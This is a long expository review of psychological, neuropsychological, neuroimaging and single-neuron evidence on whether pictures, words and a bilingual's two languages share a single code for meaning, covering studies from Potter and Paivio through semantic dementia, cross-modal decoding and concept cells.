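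The third experiment is the most informative, because the picture came last and decided whether the sentence made sense. Readers could no longer look for its name while the rest of the sentence appeared. Sixteen people judged 48 new sentences, and they took only 22 milliseconds longer when the last item was a picture instead of a word. When another sixteen people named the final item in the same sentences, pictures took 248 milliseconds longer than words. An unsuitable sentence also slowed picture naming, from 990 to 1,120 milliseconds, but did not affect word naming. Readers had apparently related the pictured object to the sentence before they found its name.

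When an adjective came before the picture, as in "seedless" followed by a drawing of grapes, people recalled less of the rest of the sentence than when the noun was a word. This initially seemed to favour the naming theory. Potter and colleagues suggested instead that readers recognise "seedless grapes" as a stock phrase, which a picture breaks up. The researchers asked eight other people to rate how familiar the phrases were. Recall was 8 percentage points better with words than with pictures for familiar phrases, but only 2 points better for the rest. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers sorted the phrases by familiarity only after seeing the result.

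People sometimes use a picture's name to understand a sentence. In an experiment with picture puns, a drawing of a padlock replaced the word "lock" in a sentence about a girl's hair. People who had not been warned about the puns rejected the sentence as implausible 71 per cent of the time, as expected if they relied on the pictured object rather than its name. They got the pun the other 29 per cent of the time, but responded more slowly. All of these experiments used concrete nouns, and Potter and colleagues do not suggest that pictures could replace verbs or adjectives so easily.

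### What people remember of a message

Experiments on speed show how people get to a meaning, and experiments on memory give some idea of what they keep. In an experiment published by Sachs in 1967, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage, they heard a test sentence and said whether it was identical to one in the passage or changed. One passage mentioned a man who sent a letter to Galileo. The test sentence might put this in the passive, which keeps the meaning, or make Galileo the sender, which changes it.

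When tested immediately, people noticed changes of both form and meaning. After another 80 syllables, or roughly fifty words, they still noticed changes of meaning but could barely detect changes of form. They might have remembered the meaning as a paraphrase in English.

Even when people seem to remember the form, they may be working it out from the meaning. In *Memory for lateral orientation of slides in picture stories*, people who had seen the slides of a story the right way round were later good at recognising which way each slide had faced. But they were also accurate about new slides that fitted the story, which they could not have remembered, so they probably worked out the direction from what was happening in the story.

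Bransford and Franks (1971) tested whether people combine the meanings of separate sentences. Participants heard sentences that each gave part of a larger idea, for example that the ants in the kitchen ate the sweet jelly on the table. One sentence might say only that the jelly was sweet, and another that the ants were in the kitchen. None of the sentences they heard stated the whole idea. Yet in a later recognition test, participants were most confident that they had heard a sentence stating all of it, and their confidence fell as sentences contained fewer of its parts. Flagg and Reynolds (1977), in *Modality of presentation and blocking in sentence recognition memory*, cite a replication by Singer. The finding suggests that people had combined the parts, but a longer sentence might also feel familiar just because it contains more familiar pieces.

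Rosenberg and Simon (1978), in *Modeling Semantic Memory*, extended this kind of test by showing some participants related ideas in French and English sentences, and others in pictures and sentences. Participants often accepted a translation as identical to something they had seen, and also accepted other items that fitted the earlier meaning. The pattern was the same in both groups. Rosenberg and Simon concluded that people combine information from two languages, or from pictures and sentences, into a single representation. A computer model built on this assumption closely predicted the results.

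However, participants accepted translations less often than items they had seen, so they must have kept some information about the form in which they saw each item. *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* describes a similar result for lists of related words. English–Spanish bilinguals more often falsely recognised words that fitted a list's theme when the test was in the language in which they had studied the list. People might store one meaning together with a note of the language, or they might store the meaning somewhat differently in each language.

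People may also make the connection only during the test. MacLeod (1986), in *Cross-modal recognition of pictures and descriptions without test-appropriate encoding*, used droodles, simple drawings that make little sense without a caption. A well-known example is two vertical lines with a few small bumps, which depict a bear climbing the far side of a tree. People who had studied only the drawings could later recognise the matching phrases, and those who had studied only the phrases could recognise the drawings. Because they had studied only one of the two, they must have linked them when they saw the test item, for example by recalling a drawing and noticing that the phrase fitted it. Participants in Rosenberg and Simon's experiment could have accepted translations in the same way, without having stored a single shared representation beforehand.

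### Paivio's two codes

The psychologist Allan Paivio developed the main alternative to a single code. In his dual-coding theory, a verbal system handles spoken and written words, and a separate nonverbal system handles images. The two are linked, so the word "dog" can call up an image and a picture of a dog can call up the word. In this theory, speech and writing share a code, but pictures and words do not, and there is no more abstract code beneath them.

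The theory's main strength is that it explains two well-established facts about memory. People remember pictures better than words (the picture-superiority effect), and concrete words such as "table" better than abstract ones such as "justice" (the concreteness effect). According to Paivio, an item that leaves a trace in both systems is easier to remember because a person can recall it from either trace. He proposed that pictures readily leave both traces, concrete words do so less readily, and abstract words usually leave only a verbal trace.

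A single-code theory needs another explanation. Pellegrino, Rosinski and colleagues (1977) suggest in *Picture-word differences in decision latency* that people reach the meaning of a picture sooner, which leaves more time to process it. Similar labels make learning harder when people study the labels themselves or pictures they have to name, but not when they study the pictures without being told to name them. This gives some reason to doubt that people automatically name every picture they learn, although they might still name some. The concreteness effect is harder for a single-code theory to explain, because the theory has to add that concrete words are connected to more information.

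Paivio also had evidence from response times. People choosing the larger of two animals, such as a mouse and an elephant, answered about 187 milliseconds faster for pictures than for words. They slowed down if the picture showed the elephant smaller than the mouse, but the printed size of the words had less effect. Paivio concluded that people compare sizes in the nonverbal system, and that words take longer because people must first call up images for them.

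Potter and Faulconer's result rules out the idea that people can categorise a picture only through its name. Dual coding could still be right if the image system also contains information about categories. Pellegrino and colleagues tested this version by showing 32 students pairs of items and asking whether both belonged to the same category, either animals or clothing. Each pair consisted of two pictures, two words, or one of each.

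If each system stores categories, a mixed pair needs an extra step, since the person has to carry the category from one system to the other before comparing. Let P be the time to get the category from a picture, W the time to get it from a word, D the time to compare and respond, and t the time to transfer information between systems. Then:

- two pictures take 2P + D
- two words take 2W + D
- a picture and a word take P + W + D + t

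The average of the first two is P + W + D, so subtracting that average from the time for a mixed pair gives an estimate of t. If there is only a single code, t should be zero.

Picture pairs took 715 milliseconds and word pairs 900, an average of 807.5. Mixed pairs took 810 with the picture on the left and 851 with the word on the left. The estimates of t are therefore about 3 and 44 milliseconds, and neither differed significantly from zero. Pellegrino and colleagues took this as evidence against two stores of categories. But the experiment could not distinguish a 44-millisecond delay from zero, so it does not rule out a quick transfer between two stores.

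The researchers then tested whether categories might belong to the verbal system and sizes to the nonverbal one. Twenty-four students judged single items, either as animals or objects or as large or small. If the division is right, words should be at a greater disadvantage in the size task, because judging a word's size or a picture's category would require a transfer between the systems. Students judged pictures about 72 milliseconds faster than words in the category task. In the size task, the advantage was about 74 milliseconds for large items, but there was none for small ones. Pellegrino and colleagues attributed this to the drawings all filling about the same area, which made a mouse look large. This explanation fits Paivio's results with elephants and mice, but the picture advantage is similar in the two tasks only if the small items, half of the total, are left out.

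Pellegrino and colleagues acknowledged that three theories still fitted their results. Memory might have a single store, or it might have separate verbal and nonverbal stores, with categories and sizes both held in the nonverbal store or both in the verbal one. The last theory required pictures to reach the verbal store quickly enough. The researchers preferred the single store because it was simpler.

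They also suspected that the speed advantage of pictures over words depends partly on how well people read. In the same kind of task, second-grade pupils responded 399 milliseconds faster to pictures than to words, and fifth-grade pupils 242 milliseconds faster. Rader had found no significant difference between pictures and words for graduate students with very high verbal scores. Much of the gap may therefore come from the time it takes to decode print.

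### Two languages and one meaning

The same question applies to words in a second language. An English speaker learning French might connect "chien" directly to the concept DOG, or connect it to the English word "dog" and reach the concept through that. In 1984 Potter, So, Von Eckardt and Feldman compared how quickly people named pictures in their second language with how quickly they translated words into it.

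If "chien" is connected only to "dog", an English speaker naming a picture in French has to recognise the animal, find "dog" and then find "chien". Translating the written word "dog" skips the slow step of finding the English name, so it should be faster, probably by about 200 milliseconds. If both words connect directly to the concept, the two tasks should take similar times, because people reach the concept about as quickly from a picture as from a word and must then find "chien" in either case. Potter and her co-authors found roughly equal times, both for proficient Chinese–English bilinguals and for English speakers who were much less proficient in French. This supported a direct link between second-language words and concepts.

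In 1988, Kroll and Curley found that people at an earlier stage of learning did translate faster than they named pictures. The French learners in the 1984 study may have been past that stage.

Kroll and Stewart (1994) combined these findings in the revised hierarchical model, which has a separate store of words for each language and one shared store of concepts. *Semantic Processing in Bilingual Aphasia* (Calabria, Grunden and colleagues, 2019) summarises its main assumptions, which are that the first language has the larger vocabulary and the stronger links to concepts, and that second-language words remain attached to their first-language equivalents. People should therefore translate into their second language mostly through the concept, but could translate back into their first using the direct link between words.

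Kroll and Stewart tested this with fluent Dutch–English bilinguals, who translated words from lists that were either mixed or grouped by category. Grouping slowed translation from Dutch into English but had no effect on translation from English into Dutch, which was faster. If the model is right, bilinguals can translate a word from English into Dutch correctly without using its meaning, so their doing so would be weak evidence on whether the languages share a code for meaning.

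But other experiments found that meaning affects translation in both directions. La Heij and colleagues (1996) reported that a picture with a related meaning helped people translate words both into and out of their second language. Brysbaert and Duyck (2010) reviewed Kroll and Stewart's model and argued for abandoning it. They found little evidence for separate vocabularies and concluded that second-language words have stronger links to meaning than the model assumed.

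Priming experiments suggest the same conclusion. People respond to a word more quickly if they have just seen one with a related meaning, and the two words can be in different languages. Calabria and colleagues report that in highly proficient bilinguals, this priming between languages is about equally strong in both directions. In less balanced bilinguals, its strength depends on the direction. Wen and van Heuven (2017) combined the results of experiments in which the first word was a masked translation of the second, and found that first-language words helped people recognise second-language words more than the reverse. A strong link from second-language to first-language words would suggest the opposite. A defender of Kroll and Stewart's model can reply that this priming depends on meaning, which second-language words activate only weakly.

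Priming has another weakness as evidence for shared meaning. A Spanish speaker who sees "perro" may activate the English word "dog", which then primes "cat" within English. Masking the first word does not prevent this, as the experiment with "east" and "thing" showed.

Translations may also share only some features of meaning, as in the models described in *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*. For an English–Dutch bilingual, "apple" and *appel* would overlap more than "justice" and *rechtvaardigheid*, because English and Dutch speakers encounter much the same fruit. An experiment using only concrete nouns could therefore overestimate how much meaning is shared across the whole vocabulary.

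### One code or fast translation

People can fit a drawing into a sentence as they read it, and they combine what they learn from French and English, or from pictures and text. They could not do this if they stored meanings completely separately for each language, or for pictures and words. People also understand pictures, at least simple drawings of familiar objects, too quickly to be silently naming them first.

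Pictures and words could still have separate codes, with faster translation between them. A picture at the end of a sentence slowed readers by 22 milliseconds, and transferring a category between systems would have taken 3 to 44 milliseconds in Pellegrino's experiment. Two codes with a link that fast would produce nearly the same behaviour as one. Pellegrino and colleagues make this point about their own surviving two-store theories, which fit the data only if storage and transfer times make the two stores work like one. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that people need a common code to translate between images and words at all. John Anderson proved that behaviour alone cannot determine the format of a representation. More precise timing could put a lower limit on the speed of translation, but proponents of two codes can always assume a faster link.

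## Brain damage and brain imaging

Brain damage might distinguish a single code from two codes with a fast link between them, which response times cannot do. If pictures and words have separate stores of meaning, damage could destroy one store and spare the other, whereas the loss of a shared store should affect both pictures and words. Brain imaging lets researchers compare the activity that a picture and a word produce without relying on the person's behavior.

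### What a loss can show

When a patient fails one task but manages another, neuropsychologists call the difference a dissociation. It shows that the second task does not need whatever the injury destroyed. But the first task may simply be harder, so researchers also look for a patient with the opposite pattern. Even finding both patterns does not prove that pictures and words have separate stores of meaning, because each also needs its own early processing. Lambon Ralph (2014), in *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*, gives the example of word deafness. People with this condition have difficulty understanding spoken words, but their knowledge of what the words refer to is intact, because they can retrieve all of it when they read the word or see a picture.

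A joint loss is ambiguous too, since one injury can destroy two neighbouring stores. It is most informative when the damage is concentrated in one place and the patient's other abilities are intact. Semantic dementia, a degenerative disease that shrinks the front part of both temporal lobes, comes close to this. People who have it gradually stop understanding words, objects and people. According to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, the loss affects every type of concept and every modality, and its severity correlates with the loss of tissue in the anterior temporal lobes.

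Elizabeth Warrington described three patients in 1975 who probably had this disease. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* recounts that they lost specific knowledge before general knowledge. Such a patient might still know that a dog is an animal after forgetting how it differs from a cat. The three patients still had good perception, short-term memory and memory for everyday events, so their mistakes did not come from failing to see the pictures or remember the questions. Alzheimer's disease can also damage knowledge of meanings, but it usually impairs memory or attention too, which makes a patient's mistakes harder to interpret.

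This pattern is a problem for a theory that Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert proposed more than a century ago, in which a concept is the joint activity of many stores, each near the part of the brain that handles one sense, movement or speech. Tasting an apple, for example, would reactivate knowledge of its look and its name. According to *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge*, the theory predicts that damage to a region that represents skilled actions should mainly impair knowledge of tools, and that only damage throughout the cortex should impair knowledge of everything. In semantic dementia, the damage spreads as the disease advances, but it always remains worst in the anterior temporal lobes.

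### One store or several

Other patients seem to lose meaning for only one kind of input. People with optic aphasia cannot name objects they see, although they can name the same objects by touch or from a spoken description. Many can mime how to use an object they cannot name, so they have recognised it to some extent. In 1988 Rosaleen McCarthy and Warrington described a man, T.O.B., who knew far more about animals from pictures than from their spoken names. When he heard the word "dolphin", he could say only that it was a fish or a bird. When he saw a picture of one, he explained that dolphins live in water and that people train them to jump.

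Warrington and Tim Shallice argued from cases like these that the brain has separate visual and verbal stores of meaning. Optic aphasia would then be a broken link between the two. On this account, a patient who sees a comb can use the visual store to recall how to use it and make the gesture, but the information never reaches the verbal store, which the patient needs to find the name.

Alfonso Caramazza and colleagues replied in 1990 that a single store could explain the same cases if pictures and words do not give equal access to it. People can tell from a fork's prongs that it can spear food, but not from the sound of the word "fork". A patient who retrieves only part of the meaning from a picture might therefore mime eating with a fork, yet not know enough to choose between the names "fork" and "spoon". The researchers also objected that the multiple-store theory was unclear. A "visual"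 store might contain only what people learn by looking, such as colours and shapes, or it might contain everything they can retrieve from a picture, including the fact that dogs bark. The brain would hold the same fact twice only in the second case.

Their explanation works better for optic aphasia than for T.O.B., because a picture of a dolphin shows its fins but not that people train it. A single store can explain his case only if he had lost much of the route from spoken names to knowledge about animals, while the route from pictures still worked.

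The hub-and-spoke theory, which Lambon Ralph defends, combines parts of both views. The "spokes" are stores near the sensory, motor and language regions, much as Wernicke and Meynert imagined. The "hub", in the anterior temporal lobes, connects them and represents how similar concepts are. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* illustrates why the spokes might not be enough. People know that a flute and a violin are similar kinds of thing, even though the two share few surface features. Damage to the hub should impair every kind of knowledge, and damage to a spoke mainly one kind. The hub spans both sides of the brain, and in computer simulations this arrangement withstands damage to one side. That may be why strokes, which rarely damage both anterior temporal lobes, seldom produce the same pattern as semantic dementia.

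In this theory, the hub's part of a meaning stays the same for pictures, words and sounds, while the spokes' parts may differ. The evidence for where the hub is located is stronger than the evidence for how it encodes meaning. *Why Are the Right and Left Hemisphere Conceptual Representations Different?* questions whether a loss in every modality implies an amodal code, meaning one that belongs to no sense or language. Damage to a region that held visual and verbal knowledge side by side would produce similar losses. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe* reports that activity patterns in the anterior temporal lobe differ with the modality of the input, which would not be expected if the hub were uniform. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, still describe how the brain binds a concept together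 as controversial.

Some patients fail at both picture and word tasks even though their knowledge is intact. Lambon Ralph distinguishes stored knowledge from the control processes that select what a task needs. For example, playing a piano requires knowledge of finger movements, while moving one across a room requires knowledge of its weight. After a stroke in frontal or parietal regions, some people can no longer reliably select the relevant knowledge. Their mistakes may extend to every modality, but that would be evidence of shared control, not a shared store.

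### Pictures without sentences, and one language without the other

People with global aphasia have lost most of their ability to use language. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021), Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues tested two men with the condition, S.A. and P.R., who had extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. The men judged whether line drawings showed plausible events. One drawing, for example, showed a police officer arresting a criminal, and its counterpart showed the criminal arresting the officer. In another task, the men judged whether a sentence matched a drawing or had the two roles reversed. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time on either task.

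| | Plausibility of drawings (% correct) | Matching sentences to drawings (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| S.A. | 91.0 | 60.8 |
| P.R. | 84.6 | 46.4 |
| Healthy people of similar age | 95.7 | 98.3 |

The men cannot have understood the drawings by silently describing them in sentences, because they could barely tell from a sentence who was arresting whom. They could still match single words to pictures, getting at least 60 of 66 right, so they may have thought of the words "officer" and "criminal", but those words fit both drawings and would not have distinguished them. A single store of meaning could explain the results as well as two, if the men could still reach it from pictures but not from sentences. The men had also lived with their injuries for 22 and 14 years, long enough for other parts of the brain to have taken over some functions.

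Bilingual patients allow a similar comparison between languages. Calabria and colleagues review two patients with degenerative diseases who had similar difficulties in Catalan and Spanish. One was worse at naming verbs than nouns in both languages, and the other had similar trouble translating in either direction. A third patient, who had aphasia, still showed normal priming from English words to related Spanish ones. Although these cases are few, they suggest that the two languages share stored meanings.

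Bilingual stroke patients often perform differently in each language. Calabria and colleagues asked eleven Catalan–Spanish bilinguals with aphasia to name pictures, either in sets from one category, such as animals, or in mixed sets. Naming is usually slower in single-category sets because related words compete. The patients had more trouble than healthy bilinguals in their weaker language. The researchers suggest that the patients inhibited that language too much, which would be a failure of control. In earlier work they describe, four patients practised naming in one language using information about meaning, and only one improved in the other language.

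Surgeons provide further evidence when they stimulate the brain of an awake patient to find areas that they should not remove. *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* (Martín-Fernández, Gabarrós and Fernandez-Coello, 2022) discusses a systematic review of 28 studies. All of them found some sites where stimulation disrupted only one language, and 82 per cent also found sites that the languages shared. However, the usual test is picture naming, which requires patients to find and pronounce a word as well as know what the picture shows. Stimulation that disrupts naming only in French may therefore affect a patient's ability to find or pronounce "chien" rather than their grasp of its meaning.

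### From shared activity to shared patterns

Ivanova and colleagues also scanned 21 healthy people who judged the same kinds of drawings and sentences. Their language areas responded more when they judged whether a drawing was plausible than when they judged which way it was moving. These areas were therefore active for both drawings and sentences, although S.A. and P.R. understood the drawings with much of this network destroyed. Activity in the same area during two tasks does not show that a task depends on it, or that the area represents the same thing in both.

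Many early imaging studies relied on this kind of overlap. In 1999 Illes and colleagues found that eight English–Spanish bilinguals used the same regions to judge the meanings of words in either language. Martín-Fernández and colleagues point out that tasks involving meaning are often harder than the tasks researchers compare them with, so some of the overlap may reflect effort. A region can also respond to two kinds of input but represent them differently. Kaplan and colleagues found several regions that responded to both the sight and the sound of objects. A classifier trained on the patterns for silent videos could identify objects from the patterns for their sounds, and vice versa, in only one of these regions, the posterior superior temporal sulcus.

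Researchers can also look for shared neurons using adaptation, the drop in a region's response when it processes similar things in succession. In 2006, Crinion and colleagues found that a word produced less activity in the underside of the left anterior temporal lobe if it followed a word with a related meaning. The drop occurred whether the two words were in the same language or different ones, in both German–English and Japanese–English bilinguals. This area is near the region that semantic dementia damages. But in 2003, Chee and colleagues found that areas sensitive to meaning overlapped with areas sensitive to a word's language in Chinese–English bilinguals.

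Cross-decoding tests for a shared code more directly than similarity analysis, which would also succeed if pictures and words shared only the geometry of their representations.

### Decoding words, pictures and sentences

In a 2011 study, Shinkareva and colleagues showed participants words and pictures for tools and dwellings. A classifier trained on brain responses to words could tell which category a picture belonged to more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and one trained on responses to pictures could do the same for words. Training on words and testing on pictures worked better than the reverse. Classifiers trained on other people's brain responses also succeeded, so the patterns were not specific to one person. However, participants were told to think of the same properties each time they saw an object, so silently listing those properties could explain some of the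 transfer. Tools and dwellings are also so different that telling them apart requires only a coarse distinction.

*Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* (2018), the Dutch–French study of naming, reading and listening, tested finer distinctions. Its 22 participants judged whether each written word named something animate and whether each spoken word named something bigger than a football. The classifier had to identify one of ten concepts, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Within each task, a classifier trained on one language could identify concepts in the other, but the regions where this worked differed between naming, reading and listening. Some of these were motor regions. In reading and listening, a concept required the same button press in both languages, so a classifier that detected which button someone was about to press could rule out several of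 the ten concepts.

When both the language and the task changed, the classifier could identify concepts from only one region, the left lingual gyrus, which is involved in vision, and only between picture naming and reading. The result had a Z-score of 4.90, which measures how reliably accuracy exceeded 10 per cent, not how high it was. The effect might come from a shared meaning, or from readers picturing what they read. Transfer between tasks was almost as rare when the language stayed the same, so the change of task seems to have mattered more than the change of language. This doesn't necessarily mean that the modalities have separate codes, since judging an object's size and naming it may use different parts of the same meaning.

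In *Common Neural System for Sentence and Picture Comprehension Across Languages*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2019) used pictures and sentences about whole events. They analysed data from 29 of the 32 people they recruited, all native Chinese speakers who had learned Japanese as adults. In each trial, participants saw two pictures, two Chinese sentences or two Japanese sentences, and decided whether the two belonged to the same event. In one pair that did, a girl threw a stone and then played hopscotch. Participants were right 92 or 93 per cent of the time in all three formats.

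The classifier's task was to distinguish coherent pairs from incoherent ones, and chance was again 50 per cent. It transferred between Chinese and Japanese in the left inferior parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. It also transferred between Japanese sentences and pictures in the left inferior parietal lobe. The whole-brain search found no transfer between Chinese sentences and pictures, but a separate analysis of regions chosen in advance did.

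The transfer between the two languages is the more secure result, because it remained significant after a second statistical correction and the transfer between Japanese and pictures did not. Neither result shows that the brain represents the girl's game of hopscotch in the same way in each format. The classifier only had to detect whether two events belonged together, and a signal of surprise or extra effort after an incoherent pair might have been enough for that.

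### When the shared signal appears

fMRI is too slow to show whether a shared pattern appears as soon as someone understands a word or only later. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head, and can follow changes over milliseconds. *Spatiotemporal Properties of Common Semantic Categories for Words and Pictures* reports MEG data from 31 people who saw 48 objects as pictures and as written words. Classifiers tried to tell big objects from small ones, mobile from still, and natural from man-made. The last distinction did not work for words, so the main results average the other two.

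The shared signal began at about 150 milliseconds for pictures and 230 for words, and lasted until about 430 for both. The later start for words makes sense if readers have to process the letters first, whereas the shape of a pictured object already gives some information about what it is. The exact times are less certain, because each measurement included data from the 25 milliseconds before and after it.

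Earlier studies found different timings. A 2019 study that used famous people and places found shared patterns from 110 milliseconds for pictures and 200 for words. A 2023 study found them at around 150 milliseconds for both, but it presented the categories in blocks, so participants could anticipate whether the next item would be an animal or a tool. A 2020 study found no transfer. The task may account for some of these differences. For example, the memory questions in the study of 48 objects encouraged people to connect pictures with words.

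### Thousands of scenes and captions

Most of these experiments used a few concepts or categories. Nikolaus and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger dataset from six people, who each saw more than 8,000 photographs and short captions over ten or eleven scanning sessions. The photographs showed everyday scenes, and each item appeared for 2.5 seconds. The researchers set aside 70 scenes for testing. Participants saw these both as photographs and as captions, about 26 times each, to reduce noise.

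Each decoder learned to convert brain activity into the list of numbers that an artificial neural network computes for the same photograph or caption. The researchers checked whether the predicted numbers were closer to those for the correct item than to those for each alternative. An accuracy of 75 per cent means that the prediction was closer to the correct item than to three-quarters of the alternatives, on average. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

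The decoders were trained on brain responses to photographs, to captions, or to both. Nikolaus and colleagues call those trained on both modality-agnostic, because they work without information about whether the person saw a photograph or a caption. The accuracies in the table are rounded. The transfer scores, 68 and 73, are published means, and the others were calculated from the published averages and differences.

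| Decoder trained on | Tested on photographs (%) | Tested on captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 88 | 68 |
| Captions | 73 | 72 |
| Both | 88 | 75 |

As is usual in such studies, a decoder trained on one modality was less accurate on another than a decoder trained on that other modality. The difference was about 15 percentage points when the decoders were tested on photographs, but only about 4 when they were tested on captions. One reason for the loss is that a decoder trained on photographs can use visual details that captions do not evoke, and its training does not discourage this. Photographs also seem to produce clearer signals, since even the decoder trained on captions did slightly better on photographs than on new captions.

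Adding photographs to the training data made the decoder better at captions, which suggests that responses to photographs and captions have something in common. Decoding was still far from exact. When the researchers searched more than 41,000 items for the best matches, the decoder found trains for a photograph of a train, but it mistook horses for zebras and a teddy bear for pizza.

A decoder trained on both photographs and captions could learn unrelated codes for the two. To find regions with a shared code, Nikolaus and colleagues therefore required each region to pass four tests. The joint decoder had to work for photographs and for captions, a decoder trained only on photographs had to work for captions, and one trained only on captions had to work for photographs. Many regions passed, mostly in the left hemisphere, with the strongest results around the border of the temporal and parietal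 lobes.

Earlier studies had disagreed about where such regions are. One had found them only in the right prefrontal cortex, and others had found various parts of a larger network on the left. The new map includes almost all the regions that earlier studies proposed, which suggests that each study found only some of them because it used few stimuli. The anterior temporal lobes, where the hub should be, were not among the strongest regions. This is weak evidence against the hub, because standard fMRI picks up a poor signal there.

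The researchers also tested the decoders on scenes that participants only imagined. Before the experiment, each participant memorised three captions. In the scanner, a number indicated which of the scenes to imagine for ten seconds. Decoders trained on both photographs and captions, but never on imagined scenes, reached 84 per cent accuracy when the alternatives were the other two imagined scenes. Accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the 70 test scenes were added as alternatives, compared with 69 per cent for decoders trained only on photographs and 70 per cent for those trained only on captions. The advantage of training on both is small, and each person imagined only three scenes. Participants had also learned the scenes from captions, so they may have recalled the words while picturing them.

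### Invariant is not the same as amodal

Nikolaus and colleagues call a pattern modality-invariant if it is similar for a photograph and a caption with the same meaning, but they do not claim that such a pattern is amodal. If the word "banana" makes a reader's visual system represent something yellow and curved, a classifier could match that activity to a photograph of a banana even though the shared pattern is visual. In 2024 Dirani and Pylkkänen reported MEG evidence that representations common to different modalities contain visual as well as semantic features. The neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder doubts that there is a sharp boundary between modality-specific and amodal representations, and proposes that representations become gradually more abstract from one stage of processing to the next.

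Nikolaus and colleagues consider the map of shared regions compatible with all the major theories they discuss. It would fit both a theory in which the brain stores knowledge of an object's shape in the visual system and one in which several regions combine information from the senses into an abstract code.

It also does not exclude silent naming or imagery, which the matching task may have encouraged. *The Language Network Reliably “Tracks” Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* argues that people are unlikely to name things silently when they watch without a task, because they gain nothing by it. The study found that activity in language areas tracked the content of nonverbal material even without a task, and that a few moments of high activity did not explain this. Occasional naming is therefore a poor explanation, but people may also name what they see out of habit.

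A classifier can transfer between pictures and words even if no single neuron responds to both. Suppose that neurons for pictures of dogs lie next to neurons for the word "dog", and that neurons for pictures of cats and the word "cat" lie together a few millimetres away. The same voxels would then respond more to dogs than to cats in either format, and a classifier would transfer between the formats, although each neuron responded to only one. Recordings from individual cells can show whether any neuron responds to both.

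## Recordings from single neurons

In the human hippocampus and nearby areas, some individual neurons respond to both a picture and the matching word. Most of the known examples come from experiments that used famous people as stimuli. A 2026 study of ordinary English and Spanish words, however, found that most neurons had different preferences in each language, but that the distances between meanings were similar in both.

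### Electrodes in epilepsy patients

When drugs do not control a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start. If other tests do not locate that tissue, they implant thin electrodes in the brain and wait for seizures to occur. In 2005, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues reported on eight such patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. The electrodes stayed in place for seven to ten days. At the tip of each electrode, eight microwires recorded the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons. Doctors chose the sites for medical reasons only. The recordings came from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

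A wire can pick up several neurons at once. Researchers try to separate them by the shapes of their spikes, and treat any mixture they cannot separate as one "multi-unit". Of the 993 units in the 2005 study, 343 were single neurons and 650 were multi-units. A multi-unit that responds to both a face and a name could contain one neuron that responds to the face and another that responds to the name, which is the same problem as with voxels on a much smaller scale.

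The samples of pictures and neurons are tiny. A session lasted about half an hour, which left time for about 90 pictures, and picked up an average of 47 units in a region with many millions of neurons.

### Cells that respond to one person

Quian Quiroga and colleagues usually started in the morning by showing about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. Later they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing that had produced a response. The patient only had to say whether each picture contained a human face. In these later sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each responded on average to 2.8 per cent of the pictures shown. Of these units, 51 responded more consistently to different views of one person or thing than to randomly chosen sets of pictures.

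One unit fired about five spikes for each picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston and almost none for most other pictures, but it did not respond when she appeared with the actor Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Eight units responded to both a picture and the matching name but to no other name, and six of them were in the hippocampus. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. In 2009 the same group added spoken names and found that responses became more invariant along the medial temporal lobe towards the hippocampus.

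The 2005 experiment showed each picture only six times, too few to tell whether a cell responded equally to different pictures and names. For *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (2020), Rey, Gori and colleagues therefore presented each item 30 times to six patients. They used three pictures of each person, the person's written name and the name spoken by a synthesised voice. Of 450 units, 35 responded, to a total of 47 identities. For 77 per cent of these identities, the unit tended to respond to different pictures of the same person. The unit responded to the written name for 38 per cent and to the spoken name for 45 per cent. It responded in all three ways for only 28 per cent, or about 13 of the 47.

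Even when a cell responded to both a face and a name, the two responses often differed. For pairs of items that both produced a response, the table shows how often Rey and colleagues found a significant difference between the two responses.

| Items compared | Different strength (% of pairs) | Different timing (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures of the same person | 20 | 8 |
| Picture and written name | 35 | 44 |
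| Picture and spoken name | 37 | 55 |

Only 7 of the 35 units had responses that let a decoder identify which picture had been shown. The responses of the 35 units therefore vary less across pictures than between pictures and words.

*Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports cells that are selective for a particular noun and become active again when patients read a pronoun referring to it. Since "she" can refer to many people, this response must depend on whom the sentence is about. Quian Quiroga's group later found that concept cells respond to a person regardless of context.

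### What the responses leave open

The researchers think a "concept cell" probably responds to more than one concept, and do not claim that each concept has one cell of its own. Quian Quiroga and colleagues argue that if testing only about a hundred pictures is enough to find one that excites a cell, the cell probably also responds to things that were not tested. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that a familiar concept activates about 0.2 per cent of neurons in the region. An average neuron would then respond to about 0.2 per cent of familiar concepts, or 20 for someone who knows 10,000 people, places and things. In Rey and colleagues' own study, seven of the 35 units responded to more than one identity, including one that responded to three television celebrities.

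Some cells may respond to a person's looks. *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons* (2025) describes cells in the amygdala and hippocampus that respond to groups of faces regardless of whose they are. In an experiment with few faces, one of these cells might seem to prefer one person. Such cells could explain a response to several photographs of Jennifer Aniston, but not a response to Halle Berry's written name.

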